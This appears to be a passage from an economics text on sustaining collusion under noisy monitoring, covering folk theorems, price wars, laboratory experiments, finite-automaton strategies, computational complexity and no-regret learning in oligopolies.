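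*Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010), a set of notes on the paper, distinguishes several versions of the theorem. If the signals meet the identifiability condition and also distinguish each player's own actions from one another at some combination of actions, patient players can sustain payoffs that beat the static Nash outcome for everyone. Most games have such a combination if there are at least as many possible signals as any two players have actions between them. To support payoffs down to the minmax level, it is enough that the signals also distinguish a player's own actions whatever definite actions the others choose. (Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of one lemma. The lemma was correct, and an *Erratum* gives a new proof.)

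In a repeated partnership studied by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, the partners see only success or failure, and the chance of success depends on their combined effort. With only these two signals, they can't tell who shirked, and failure is never overwhelming evidence that anyone did. Their best equilibria therefore fall short of full cooperation by at least some fixed amount, however patient the partners are.

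Firms in Green and Porter's market can be told apart even though the price depends only on total output, for example by assigning them unequal outputs. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin write that the market's equilibria are "necessarily inefficient only because they are symmetric". If firm 1 is producing at full capacity and firm 2 is producing nothing, firm 1 can only lower total output and firm 2 can only raise it, so a low price suggests that firm 2 deviated.

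Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, consider the opposite case, where firms see each other's sales but not each other's prices. They consider this a good description of what the lysine and vitamin cartels could observe. They show that in a class of symmetric markets, punishing all firms equally cannot sustain any collusion, but unequal punishments can.

### More patience or shorter periods

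The folk theorem concerns discount factors δ close to 1. If r is the annual interest rate and Δ is the length of a period in years, then δ = e^(−rΔ), so δ is close to 1 when firms care about the future (low r) or act often (small Δ). At an interest rate of 10 percent, δ is 0.905 for annual decisions, 0.992 for monthly ones and 0.9997 for daily ones.

With perfect information, lowering the interest rate, shortening the time for which players must hold their actions fixed, and reporting accumulated information sooner all have the same effect on cooperation. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) showed that their effects differ when information is noisy. A lower interest rate always makes more cooperation possible, but when the rate is already low, the other two changes make less cooperation possible.

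Their signals are separate events that arrive at random. Suppose bad news arrives once a year on average if both firms in the simplified duopoly comply and three times a year if one cheats. In any short period, R is about 3. By the formula above, the firms can earn up to 11,250 − 1,250/2 = 10,625 a month, which is still more than under competition.

Suppose instead that the signals are good news, which arrives on average three times a year if the firms comply and once if one cheats. A period without news is then the sign of cheating. The chance of no news in a year is 5 percent if everyone complies and 37 percent if one firm cheats, so the ratio R is about 7.4. Over a single day, the chances are 99.2 and 99.7 percent, so R is barely above 1. Punishing often enough to deter cheating would then cost far more than the cartel earns, so even firms with an interest rate close to zero could not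 collude.

### When firms react too quickly

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study information that arrives continuously, such as a price that always fluctuates slightly. Suppose the firms in the simplified duopoly can change their outputs 100 times a month instead of once. Each period then lasts about seven hours, which leaves less time for random movements to cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average price rises from 25 to 250. Cheating still lowers the price by 25, which is now a tenth of a standard deviation.

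The R of a trigger two standard deviations below the normal price has fallen from 7 to 1.26. With that trigger, price wars would cost each firm about 4,770 a month, nearly four times what it gains from the cartel. To earn anything from collusion, the firms need an R above 2, which requires a trigger almost seven standard deviations below normal. The price would fall that far so rarely that only a punishment costing more than 3 trillion could deter cheating. At an interest rate of 1 percent a month, all the cartel's future profits are worth only about 1.1 million to each firm.

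The gain from cheating for one period shrinks in proportion to the period's length. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that the probability of a false alarm has to shrink more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of that length. As periods get shorter, the number of false alarms per year therefore increases without limit, and the best equilibrium profit falls to the static Nash level.

Collusion can lose most of its value well before that limit. One numerical example uses a scaled-down version of the quantity duopoly with an annual interest rate of 10 percent. If the firms can change output 100 times a year, they can earn at most 1.5 percent more than under competition, while a perfect cartel would earn 12.5 percent more. Very infrequent decisions also make collusion difficult, so the firms do best at an intermediate frequency.

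Ignoring the daily noise and judging the average price at the end of the month doesn't solve the problem, because the firms can see the price during the month. After a few high prices, a price war is unlikely, so a firm can safely overproduce. After a few low prices, both firms would want to cut output to avoid a war, and each expects the other to bear part of that cost. Each therefore overproduces from the start. Sannikov and Skrzypacz consider this expectation the main reason that monthly averaging fails.

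Moving profit between firms doesn't work either. Suppose two firms take turns as monopolist, one staying idle while the other produces. To stop the idle firm from producing secretly, they could extend the monopolist's turn whenever the price is low. But the monopolist would then overproduce to push the price down. Cash payments have the same problem, because any transfer that discourages one firm from producing more encourages the other to do so.

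Collusion is still impossible in a version where prices carry over from one period to the next, even though an observer could easily tell from the price level whether the firms were colluding. The firms know how the cartel is doing, but they base each decision to punish on the latest small movement in the price.

### How cartels escape the result

The impossibility result depends on several features of the market, and a cartel may be able to change them.

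| Feature that prevents collusion | What can restore it |
|---|---|
| The signal depends only on total output | Data on each firm's sales, or sufficiently different products |
| Information arrives gradually | Sudden bad news that cheating makes more frequent |
| Firms respond quickly to new information | Delayed reports, or periodic surveys that firms use instead of the price |
| Either firm can always expand | Capacity limits combined with cash transfers |
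| Punishments have a limited size | Unlimited payments to outsiders, enforced by contract |

The proof covers strategies that depend only on public information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect the result to hold when firms also respond to their own secret past choices, but they have not proved it. Continuous noise alone need not prevent cooperation, since Bernard and Frei (2016) proved a folk theorem for games with this kind of noise in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*. Cooperation is difficult in the duopoly because the noise is combined with a signal that doesn't reveal which firm deviated.

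The lysine cartel seems to have learned of this problem from experience. Its members first set a target price and watched whether the market met it. When prices were low, the European producers blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but they couldn't prove it from the price. The members then had their trade association collect each firm's output figures every month, and a firm that had sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The new information arrived more slowly but identified which firm had cheated, and the punishment transferred profit between members instead of destroying it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's account of the cartel fits their theory well, though one case isn't enough to show that the frequency of decisions caused the first scheme to fail.

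Collecting such data creates evidence for the authorities. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) models firms that can meet and show each other verified records of past output, but risk a fine by doing so. If the fine isn't too large, meeting is most profitable for firms with intermediate discount factors. Very patient firms can deter all cheating without meetings, and very impatient ones would cheat openly, so their rivals would learn nothing new from the records. Members of the choline chloride cartel met every six months to compare their sales.

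Firms could also agree to act less often. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this works only if each firm can check how quickly the others can adjust. Otherwise every firm secretly chooses the most flexible technology and the cartel fails.

### Noisy signals in the laboratory

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) tested how noise affects cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9. Each player earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the cooperator 15. After each round, both players saw the same number, which was random noise added to 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had. They didn't see their points until the repeated game ended, so they couldn't use them to work out what the other player had done.

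The experiment had 240 participants in six treatments. In the table, 0 is the payoff from constant defection and 1 is the payoff from constant cooperation. The observed figures exclude the early games, when players were still learning.

| Treatment | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest symmetric equilibrium payoff | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 | 0.845 |
| Low noise | 1.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
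| Medium noise | 5.7 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| High noise | 14.1 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | – | 0 | 0.270 |
| New partner every round, no noise | 0 | 0 | 0.418 |

The formula for joint punishment gives the theoretical maximum in the three noisy treatments. On this scale, defecting gains a third of a point and makes a very low signal 7.4 times as likely with low noise, 1.65 times as likely with medium noise and only 1.22 times as likely with high noise. With high noise the formula gives a negative number, so no amount of patience would allow cooperation in a symmetric equilibrium.

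Payoffs fell with each increase in noise, as the theory predicts. With experience, players cooperated more in the first three treatments, where cooperation was an equilibrium, and less in the other three. In the first round of the last game, 85 percent cooperated in the first three treatments and 41 percent in the other three.

Payoff levels fit the theory less well. Payoffs were below the theoretical maximum when there was little noise and above it when there was a lot. Some of this cooperation had nothing to do with deterrence, because players also cooperated when they met a new partner every round. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that favour cooperation. Payoffs with high noise were not significantly different from those with changing partners, so I would give more weight to the differences between treatments than to the levels.

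Players used simple strategies. In every treatment except medium noise, the strategy that best described their play was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and defect otherwise. Unlike grim trigger, this rule lets cooperation resume after a good signal. Some players kept responding to the signal even with high noise, when it carried very little information.

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), a later experiment, found that players used more complex strategies when signals were noisy than when information was perfect. They were also more lenient, which reduced the damage from false alarms. They sustained cooperation even when each player received a separate private signal.

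In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested how faster reactions affect collusion. Participants played a quantity duopoly with a noisy price, and the experimenters varied how long players had to wait before changing output. Reacting quickly normally helps players collude, but this advantage disappeared when they couldn't see each other's outputs.

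## How much memory and computation punishment strategies need

Many players in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment followed a threshold rule that is far simpler than the strategies in the proofs of the folk theorem. Collusion requires each player to carry out its strategy month after month, somebody to find a strategy whose threats work, and the rivals to agree on it, because a threat deters a firm only if the firm expects it. Economists who say that collusion takes sophisticated players could mean any of these demands, which can fall on different people. For example, a sales clerk can follow a cartel's rules without being able to design them, and an economist with that ability may have no way of getting rivals to adopt the rules.

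### Strategies as automata

Game theorists often measure how complex a strategy is to carry out by writing it as an automaton and counting the states it needs. An automaton is a finite set of internal states, with an action for each state and rules for moving between them.

Grim trigger needs two states, because the firm makes 75 units until somebody cheats and 100 units forever after. A punishment that lasts T periods needs T + 1 states, one for cooperation and one for each period of punishment, because the firm has to know how much of the punishment is left. Green and Porter describe their scheme as a chain of such states. A low price starts the chain, and the firm then moves to the next state each period, whatever the price. Their example with ten-week price wars needs 11 states.

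The table shows how many states some strategies need in the simplified duopoly, where each firm makes either 75 or 100 units and sees what its rival made. It also shows how much of the past a firm must recall if it has no other way of keeping track.

| Strategy | States | What the firm must recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always make 75 | 1 | Nothing |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | Its rival's last output |
| Grim trigger | 2 | Both firms' last outputs |
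| Punish for three months, then return to 75 | 4 | Both firms' outputs in the last three months |

Grim trigger needs so little memory because a firm that made 100 units last month can tell from its own output that a punishment is under way. If the firm remembered only its rival's output, a rival that had cheated and then gone back to 75 units would look as if it had never cheated.

### Why the last price is not enough

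Firms that recall only the last market price cannot tell how long a punishment has lasted. Suppose each firm in the simplified duopoly makes 75 units if last month's price was at least 125, and 100 units if it was lower. The price is normally 150, but weak demand one month lowers it to 120. Each firm makes 100 units the next month, which lowers the price to 100. That is also below 125, so they make 100 units again, and the price war never ends. The firms can't tell whether the price is low because somebody cheated or because they are already punishing.

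If the price is noisy, a randomly high price eventually ends the war. With the noise from the last section (standard deviation 25), the price has a 16 percent chance of reaching 125 in any month of the war, so wars last about six months on average. But a firm can raise this chance to 50 percent by cutting its own output to 75 during the war. At δ = 0.98, where the rule is just enough to deter cheating in normal months, this cut lowers the firm's profit by 625 now but raises its expected later profit by about 1,260, so the firm would abandon the punishment. At this level of noise, no other trigger price makes firms willing both to cooperate in normal months and to fight in a war.

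Green and Porter's firms avoid this problem by ignoring the price until the price war has lasted a set number of periods, so no firm gains by pushing the price up. That requires a count of the periods elapsed, which the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations lack because they store only the last period's prices.

Firms need less memory if a public random draw, rather than a count of months, decides when a price war ends. In the original duopoly with perfect information, suppose that each month of a war has a one in three chance of being the last. The firms then need only two states, because they have to know whether a war is on but not when it began. The war lasts three months on average and deters cheating if δ is at least 0.643. A war of exactly three months requires a δ of at least 0.584, so the random ending requires slightly more patient firms.

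### When unused threats cost money

Players may have to pay to maintain even a simple threat. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes that players pay a tiny fee per period for every state in their automaton, whether or not they use it. Two players play forever, and each cares first about its average payoff, without discounting. If two automata earn the same average payoff, the player chooses the smaller one.

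Suppose both firms in the simplified duopoly use grim trigger. Each makes 75 units forever, so neither reaches its punishment state. If firm 1 drops that state and always makes 75 units, it still earns 11,250 a month and saves the fee. A pair of grim triggers is therefore not an equilibrium, and neither is a pair of tit-for-tats, for the same reason. Once firm 1 has dropped its punishment state, firm 2 faces no threat and can make 100 units and earn 12,500 every month.

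Rubinstein also requires each automaton to remain the best choice at every later stage of play. A firm therefore can't justify a punishment state that it uses only at the beginning, because it would drop the state afterwards. Under these conditions, players can't cooperate constantly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other.

In the simplified duopoly, the firms could take turns, with one making 100 units while the other makes 75. Each would earn 10,937.50 a month on average, which is more than under competition but less than in the cartel. If a firm refuses to take its turn at 75, its rival keeps making 100 until it does. This threat adds no states to the rival's strategy, because the rival already needs a state in which it makes 100.

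Cooperation becomes possible again in Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, where each automaton must be the best choice only at the start. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, explain that the players begin with a long punishment phase and cooperate only afterwards. Both players need their punishment states to get through this phase, so neither can drop them, and the states remain available if somebody cheats later. This version also covers games with a discount factor close to 1. It still allows fewer outcomes than the folk theorem, because each action by one player must always be paired with one particular action by the other.

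Both models assume that a player would switch to a vastly larger automaton for even a tiny gain in payoff. Hernández and Solan instead subtract a small cost per state from the player's average payoff, and they let players choose their automata at random. As the cost approaches zero, almost every payoff in the two-player folk theorem becomes possible again, as long as each player gets more than its rival can hold it to without randomizing. The result also depends on randomization, because charging for states makes no difference by itself. A player that can't predict its rival's automaton would need a large, costly one to find its weaknesses.

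Rubinstein's argument also depends on perfect information, under which firms never carry out their threats. In Green and Porter's model, weak demand regularly starts price wars. A firm that had dropped its punishment states would keep making 75 units while its rivals made 100, and would lose money in every war. Firms in noisy markets therefore have a reason to keep their punishment states even if each one costs something.

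### How limited memory can help cooperation

In a game with a known last period, limits on memory can make cooperation easier. Suppose the simplified duopoly lasts twelve months and the firms don't discount future profits. Without memory limits, cooperation unravels from the last month, when each firm wants to make 100 units. But if its rival always makes 75, a firm sees the same thing every month and can recognize the twelfth only by counting. Making 75 units for eleven months and 100 in the twelfth therefore takes twelve states.

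Now suppose that neither firm can have more than eleven states, and that both use grim trigger. A firm can start cheating no later than the eleventh month. If it starts then, it gains 1,250 that month and loses 1,250 in the twelfth, when its rival retaliates. Starting earlier costs it more. Neither firm can gain by cheating, so the cartel can last all twelve months.

Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). His later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives the exact conditions. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds, T, is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, some equilibrium gives each player a payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For example, if k is 3 and 1,000 rounds are enough, the automata can have from 10 to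 a billion states.

In these equilibria the players randomize, and they can require each other to reproduce long, unpredictable patterns of play. An automaton with a billion states could easily count to 1,000, but if it devotes its states to these patterns, it has too few left to keep track of the last round.

Cooperation is possible even if only one of the two players has a limited number of states. The smaller automaton's number of states can grow with the number of rounds, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. If both automata are exponentially large, the players defect throughout.

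In games without a last round, the equilibrium payoffs depend on how unequal the players' automata are in size. Elchanan Ben-Porath studied zero-sum games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A player can eventually predict its opponent and win every round, but only if its automaton has exponentially more states. If neither player has such an advantage, the equilibrium payoffs in two-player games approach those of the folk theorem as both automata grow. A firm with ten times its rival's memory might therefore still be unable to predict the rival's choices.

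### What players can do with a short record

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) showed in *Repeated games with one-memory* that patient players often need to recall only the previous period. Robert Aumann had suggested in 1981 that short memories might reduce the number of equilibria in repeated games. The 2009 folk theorem requires rich action sets, so that players can always choose a slightly different action, as when a firm can change its output by any small amount. With two players, it also requires a common punishment that works against both.

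Having many possible actions helps because players can use their current actions to record the past. In the original duopoly, firms that recall only last month's outputs can still carry out a two-month punishment. After any cheating, both firms make 100 units in the first month and 101 in the second. If both made 100 last month, one month of punishment remains, and if both made 101, they return to 75. If either firm makes anything else, the punishment starts again. This deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.66.

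In the simplified duopoly, firms can't leave themselves such a message. After a month in which both made 100 units, they must either always return to 75 or never return. If they always return, cheating costs only 1,250 the following month, which is worth less than the 1,250 gained today, so they are left with permanent punishment. In some games with few actions, players who recall only one period can't support any efficient outcome, however patient they are.

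A longer memory solves this problem, but not for every strategy. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, give the example of two players who take turns cooperating while the other defects. They remember the last M periods and defect forever if any of those periods breaks the pattern. Suppose the only error is in the oldest period they remember. Both players are then supposed to defect, but the player who would have been next to cooperate can cooperate anyway. The error then drops out of memory, the new period fits the pattern, and the players go back to taking turns. The threat of permanent punishment therefore isn't credible, however large M is.

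Barlo and colleagues solve this by having players regularly perform special sequences of actions. Each sequence identifies the path the players are on, so they don't need to remember how they got there. With a long enough but finite memory, patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, provided minmax punishments don't require randomizing. This works even with few actions and only two players, but the strategies are intricate because players must also have a reason to perform these sequences.

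Noise makes short memories more of a handicap. If the firms in the duopoly saw only a noisy price, they couldn't tell whether a rival had made 100 or 101 units. According to Barlo and colleagues, Cole and Kocherlakota studied a noisy prisoner's dilemma in which both players must respond to signals in the same way. They found that for some payoffs and noise levels, the only equilibrium with finite memory is to defect every period, however patient the players are, while players with unlimited memory can do better. Hörner and Olszewski proved a folk theorem for finite memory by letting players respond differently and assuming a rich set of signals. In their theorem, more patient players may need longer memories.

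### Finding an equilibrium

A strategy that is easy to follow may still be hard to find. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, found such an algorithm for two-player repeated games where players care about their average payoffs. The folk theorem makes this possible. With two players, finding the harshest punishment means solving a zero-sum game, which can also be done in polynomial time. The algorithm can then find a schedule of actions that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs, enforced by the threat of punishing anyone who departs from it.

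Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that this approach fails with three players, because computing a player's minmax payoff is then NP-hard. A fast method for computing it would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They prove this with a game based on a network. Two punishers can hold the third player to a certain payoff only if the points of the network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is known to be NP-hard.

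Players might still find an equilibrium that doesn't use minmax punishments. To show that finding one is also hard, Borgs and colleagues start with any two-player game that is played once and add a third player, the kibitzer. The kibitzer picks one of the other two and names an action this player could have taken instead. If the alternative would have earned more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player the difference.

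The kibitzer can expect to make money whenever the other two are not playing a Nash equilibrium of the original game. But every player can guarantee itself at least zero on average, and the payoffs always add up to zero, so in equilibrium nobody can expect to gain. The two players must therefore play a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every period, even though the new game repeats forever. So a fast method for finding equilibria of all three-player repeated games would also find equilibria of all two-player one-shot games quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for the one-shot games, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a close approximation to an equilibrium is no easier.

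This result applies to methods that have to work for every game, including very large ones. Players in the kibitzer's game also have nothing to gain from cooperating, although Borgs and colleagues explain how to modify the game so that they do. A cartel has to solve only one game, usually a much simpler one. If its members know the competitive output, they can use Nash reversion, and checking whether it deters cheating takes a few lines of arithmetic, hardly more for ten identical firms than for two.

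In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013) dispute the result even for general games. They point out that Borgs and colleagues limit the computing power of players who follow the strategy but not of those who deviate from it, and don't let players remember earlier computations. If all players have limited computing power and some memory, and secure public-key encryption exists, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. Public-key encryption lets people exchange secrets even if others can read all their messages.

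In this equilibrium, the players repeat an agreed sequence of actions. If one of them deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other an encrypted random number, which lets them coordinate a punishment that the deviator can't predict. Halpern and colleagues also give a version with credible threats, in which punishments end after a limited time and players keep changing their encryption keys. Real cartels don't need such a scheme to punish a member, because they can flood the market.

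### Which strategies people use

Laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely use complex strategies when they can see what the other player did. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, experienced subjects mostly used tit-for-tat, which needs only two states, or unconditional defection, which needs one.

That finding is an estimate, because different strategies can produce the same choices. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette instead asked participants to design strategies that would play for them, which barely changed how they behaved. Some chose tit-for-tat or grim trigger, but few chose win-stay-lose-shift, which theorists admire because it repeats an action that did well and switches after a bad result. Like the other two, it has only two states, so its complexity can't explain why people avoided it.

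Noise gives players a reason to use more states. If two firms in the simplified duopoly play tit-for-tat and one makes 100 units by mistake, its rival makes 100 the next month, and they keep taking turns doing so. Each then averages 10,937.50 instead of 11,250 until another mistake changes the pattern. A firm can avoid this by retaliating only after two bad months in a row, which takes three states.

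In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) ran a prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving and tried to return to cooperation after a punishment. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette later found similarly that players use more complex and more lenient strategies when signals are noisy. But a strategy like the one with three states is still far simpler than those in most folk theorem proofs, so ordinary people can carry out a punishment.

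### Agreeing on the same strategy

Agreement is the harder requirement, because no firm can meet it alone. In Green and Porter's model, all firms must have the same trigger price and price-war length in mind, and each must know its own share of output. Green and Porter assume that firms agree on this arrangement explicitly, partly because it is complex.

A small misunderstanding about how long price wars last can delay the return to collusion by many months. Suppose the firms in the simplified duopoly both have a trigger price of 130, but firm 1 thinks that price wars last three months and firm 2 thinks they last four. One month of weak demand starts a war, and there is no noise after that. Firm 1 goes back to 75 units in month 4, while firm 2 is still making 100. The price is only 125, so firm 1 starts a new war in month 5, just as firm 2 goes back to 75. The price is 125 again, so firm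 2 starts another war in month 6. The firms keep going back to 75 in different months until month 20, when both do so together.

The war therefore lasts 19 months, although both firms count correctly and neither means to cheat. Each time a firm goes back to 75, it sees a low price and has reason to think its rival is cheating. More memory or computing power would help only if a firm used it to work out what its rival believed.

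Simpler strategies leave less room for misunderstanding. Two firms using grim trigger need to agree only on how much each should produce, since any departure ends the cartel for good. But grim trigger is very costly when signals are noisy, so firms with noisy signals have the greatest need for temporary punishments, which require them to agree on more. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in 2019 that players could remain miscoordinated in the long run even with perfect information. Those players could not talk to each other, and firms that could talk earned more in Fonseca and Normann's laboratory markets.

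## The argument that myopic players cannot collude

Firms that can talk to each other may manage to agree on a punishment, but the agreement is useless if they have no reason to fear it. This is the basis of the argument that myopic firms cannot collude:

1. Unless prices are at the static Nash level, at least one firm could earn more this month by acting differently, usually by undercutting its rivals.
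2. Only the fear of losing more later stops a firm from taking that gain.
3. A myopic firm has no such fear, either because it gives later losses no weight or because the firms are too simple to carry out a threat.
4. Myopic firms therefore undercut each other until prices reach the static Nash level.

Cho and Williams list patience among the usual conditions for collusion, along with communication, agreement and the ability to handle complex strategies. They write that "unless a firm cares about future profits, no punishment is effective". According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), economists typically hold the closely related view that prices above the competitive level come either from threats or from a seller's failure to maximize its own profit.

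Sceptics about collusion between pricing algorithms have relied more on the difficulty of coordination than on impatience. Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, points to laboratory evidence that firms need to exchange information to collude when there are more than two of them, and to research in which algorithms learned only limited communication. Schwalbe concludes that algorithmic collusion seems "far more difficult to achieve than legal scholars have often assumed". Kühn and Tadelis also argue that algorithms struggle to coordinate without communicating. These objections apply to patient algorithms too, and they are weaker when there are only two sellers. The argument from myopia goes further, because it implies that firms with no concern for the future could not collude even if they communicated regularly.

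### What the argument proves

Suppose both firms in the quantity duopoly have δ = 0, and consider any month after any history. Their strategies prescribe outputs q₁ and q₂ for that month. Firm 1 gives later profits zero weight, so its strategy is a best reply only if q₁ maximizes that month's profit against q₂. The same is true of firm 2. The two outputs are therefore best replies to each other, so they form a static Nash outcome, which in this market is 100 units each. This holds after every history, so no earlier agreement, threat or record of cooperation changes what the firms produce.

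The proof works for any stage game and any number of players, and it allows for random choices and noisy signals that everyone sees. If the stage game has several static Nash outcomes, the players can switch between them in response to the past, but they can't play anything else. In a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect, the same reasoning still covers every month that play can reach.

The proof requires every player's δ to be exactly zero. In the quantity duopoly, firms with any positive δ can keep the price at least slightly above 100, although the full cartel needs a δ of at least 1/9. The proof also does not cover a patient firm that faces a rival with δ = 0, since the patient firm may prefer not to play its static best reply.

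A similar proof covers players with no memory, however patient they are. If a firm's rivals can't respond to the past, nothing the firm does this month affects what they do later, so it does best by maximizing each month's profit separately. When every firm does this, the result is a static Nash outcome.

In the duopoly, collusion fails if just one firm has no memory. Suppose firm 2 has to fix all its future outputs in advance. After any history, firm 1 does best by playing its static best reply to the output firm 2 has scheduled for that month, so a threat to do anything else is not credible. Firm 2 therefore faces a rival that won't react to it, and it also plays its static best reply. But the proof no longer works if both firms can remember a single month, because that is enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

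Neither proof covers own-payoff learning, because both assume equilibrium. Whether learners end up at the static Nash outcome depends on how they learn.

### Best replies and imitation

A simple myopic rule is to play the best reply to the rival's output last month. According to *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019), Augustin Cournot analysed this rule in 1838 and proved that it leads to the static Nash outcome. If both firms in the duopoly start at the cartel output of 75 units, each makes 112.5 units the next month, then 93.75, 103.1 and 98.4. Output alternates above and below the Nash level of 100, and the gap halves each month. The price falls from 150 to 75, rises to 112.5, and eventually settles near 100. Neither firm is punishing the other, although the sharp fall and partial recovery in price look like a brief price war.

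With three firms, outputs do not settle down under this rule. If each firm starts at 50 units, a third of the cartel output, its best reply to the other two is 100 units. When all three make 100, the best reply is 50 again. The price therefore alternates between 150 and zero, and each firm averages 3,750 a month, less than the 5,625 it would earn in the static Nash outcome. The firms avoid this cycle if they reply to their rivals' average output since the start, a rule known as fictitious play. Each then makes 75 units, the static Nash output for three firms, from the third month on.

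Firms that know little about demand might instead copy whoever is doing best. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) showed that this leads to even lower prices than the argument predicts. Suppose both firms in the duopoly make 100 units until firm 1 makes 110 by mistake. The price falls to 90, so firm 1 earns 9,900 and firm 2 earns 9,000. Both earn less than before, but firm 2 copies firm 1 because firm 1 earned more. Each then makes 110 units and earns 8,800. If firm 1 had made 90 units by mistake, it would have earned less than firm 2 and gone back to 100.

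All firms receive the same price, so the largest producer earns the most as long as the price is above cost. Imitation therefore pushes output up until the price equals cost. In the duopoly, each firm then produces about 150 units and the price is near zero. Economists call this the Walrasian outcome, which firms would also reach if they ignored their own effect on the price.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) found in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the theory is fragile. If the firms' costs differ even slightly, every outcome in which all firms make the same choice occurs some of the time in the long run. In their experiments, however, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well.

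*From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) reports a much longer experiment that ended differently. Participants played a quantity game for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. They saw everyone's outputs and profits but did not know how profits depended on output. The table shows the benchmarks for two players.

| Outcome for two players | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
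|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit maximum | 0.1 | 600 | 69 |
| Static Nash outcome | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Walrasian outcome | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Outputs reached very competitive levels within 50 periods, as theories of imitation predict and as shorter experiments had found. By about period 100 they had begun to fall. They fell past the static Nash level without leveling off, and pairs of players ended up close to full collusion.

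The estimates of Friedman and colleagues suggest that participants stopped copying the most profitable player and instead matched the others' outputs, or kept moving their own output in the same direction as long as their profit rose. Matching acts as a punishment for a player who expands, since rivals soon expand too, and as a reward for one who cuts back.

The participants never learned their best replies, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that they did not understand Nash reversion. Players can therefore carry out an effective threat without being able to explain it, which is evidence against the claim that simple players can't punish. It doesn't contradict the result for δ = 0, because the participants had many periods ahead of them and good reason to care about later profits.

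### Regret and swap regret

We can also classify learning rules by the performance they guarantee. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines a learner's regret as how much more it would have earned per period by always playing the best single action, taking everyone else's past actions as given. A no-regret learner's regret shrinks to zero over time. The calculation ignores any effect of today's action on rivals' later behaviour, so it applies the standard of a myopic player (δ = 0) even to a patient learner.

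When firms choose quantities, no-regret learning is enough to produce a competitive price. If the duopolists make 100 + a and 100 + b units in some month, firm 1 would have earned a² + ab more by making 100, and firm 2 would have earned b² + ab more. These amounts sum to (a + b)², which is never negative. If neither firm would have done better in the long run by always making 100, the average of (a + b)² must go to zero. The price is 100 − (a + b), so it stays close to 100 in almost every month. Nadav and Piliouras (2010), in *No regret learning in oligopolies*, proved a more general result. They also found that the result fails when firms set prices.

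To see how the argument fails, consider two sellers with no costs who each choose a whole-dollar price every month. A customer who will pay up to $10 buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the revenue if their prices are equal. The static Nash outcomes are that both charge $1 or both charge $2. Now suppose both charge $10, then $6, then $4, and keep repeating this cycle.

| Price both sellers charge | What each earns | What a seller would earn at a constant $5 | What it would earn by charging $1 less each month |
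|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $5 | $9 |
| $6 | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $2 | $0 | $3 |
| **Total** | **$10** | **$10** | **$17** |

No constant price would have earned either seller more than $10 over the three months, so neither has any regret. Yet the average price is $6.67, far above the competitive level, and each seller could have earned more every month by undercutting the other.

Swap regret measures this missed opportunity. For each price a seller has charged, we calculate how much more it would have earned in the months when it charged that price if it had charged the best alternative instead. The seller's swap regret is the sum of these amounts, which is $7 per cycle in the example. When no player has swap regret, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. Their actions may follow a common pattern, but none of them could gain by consistently replacing one action with another.

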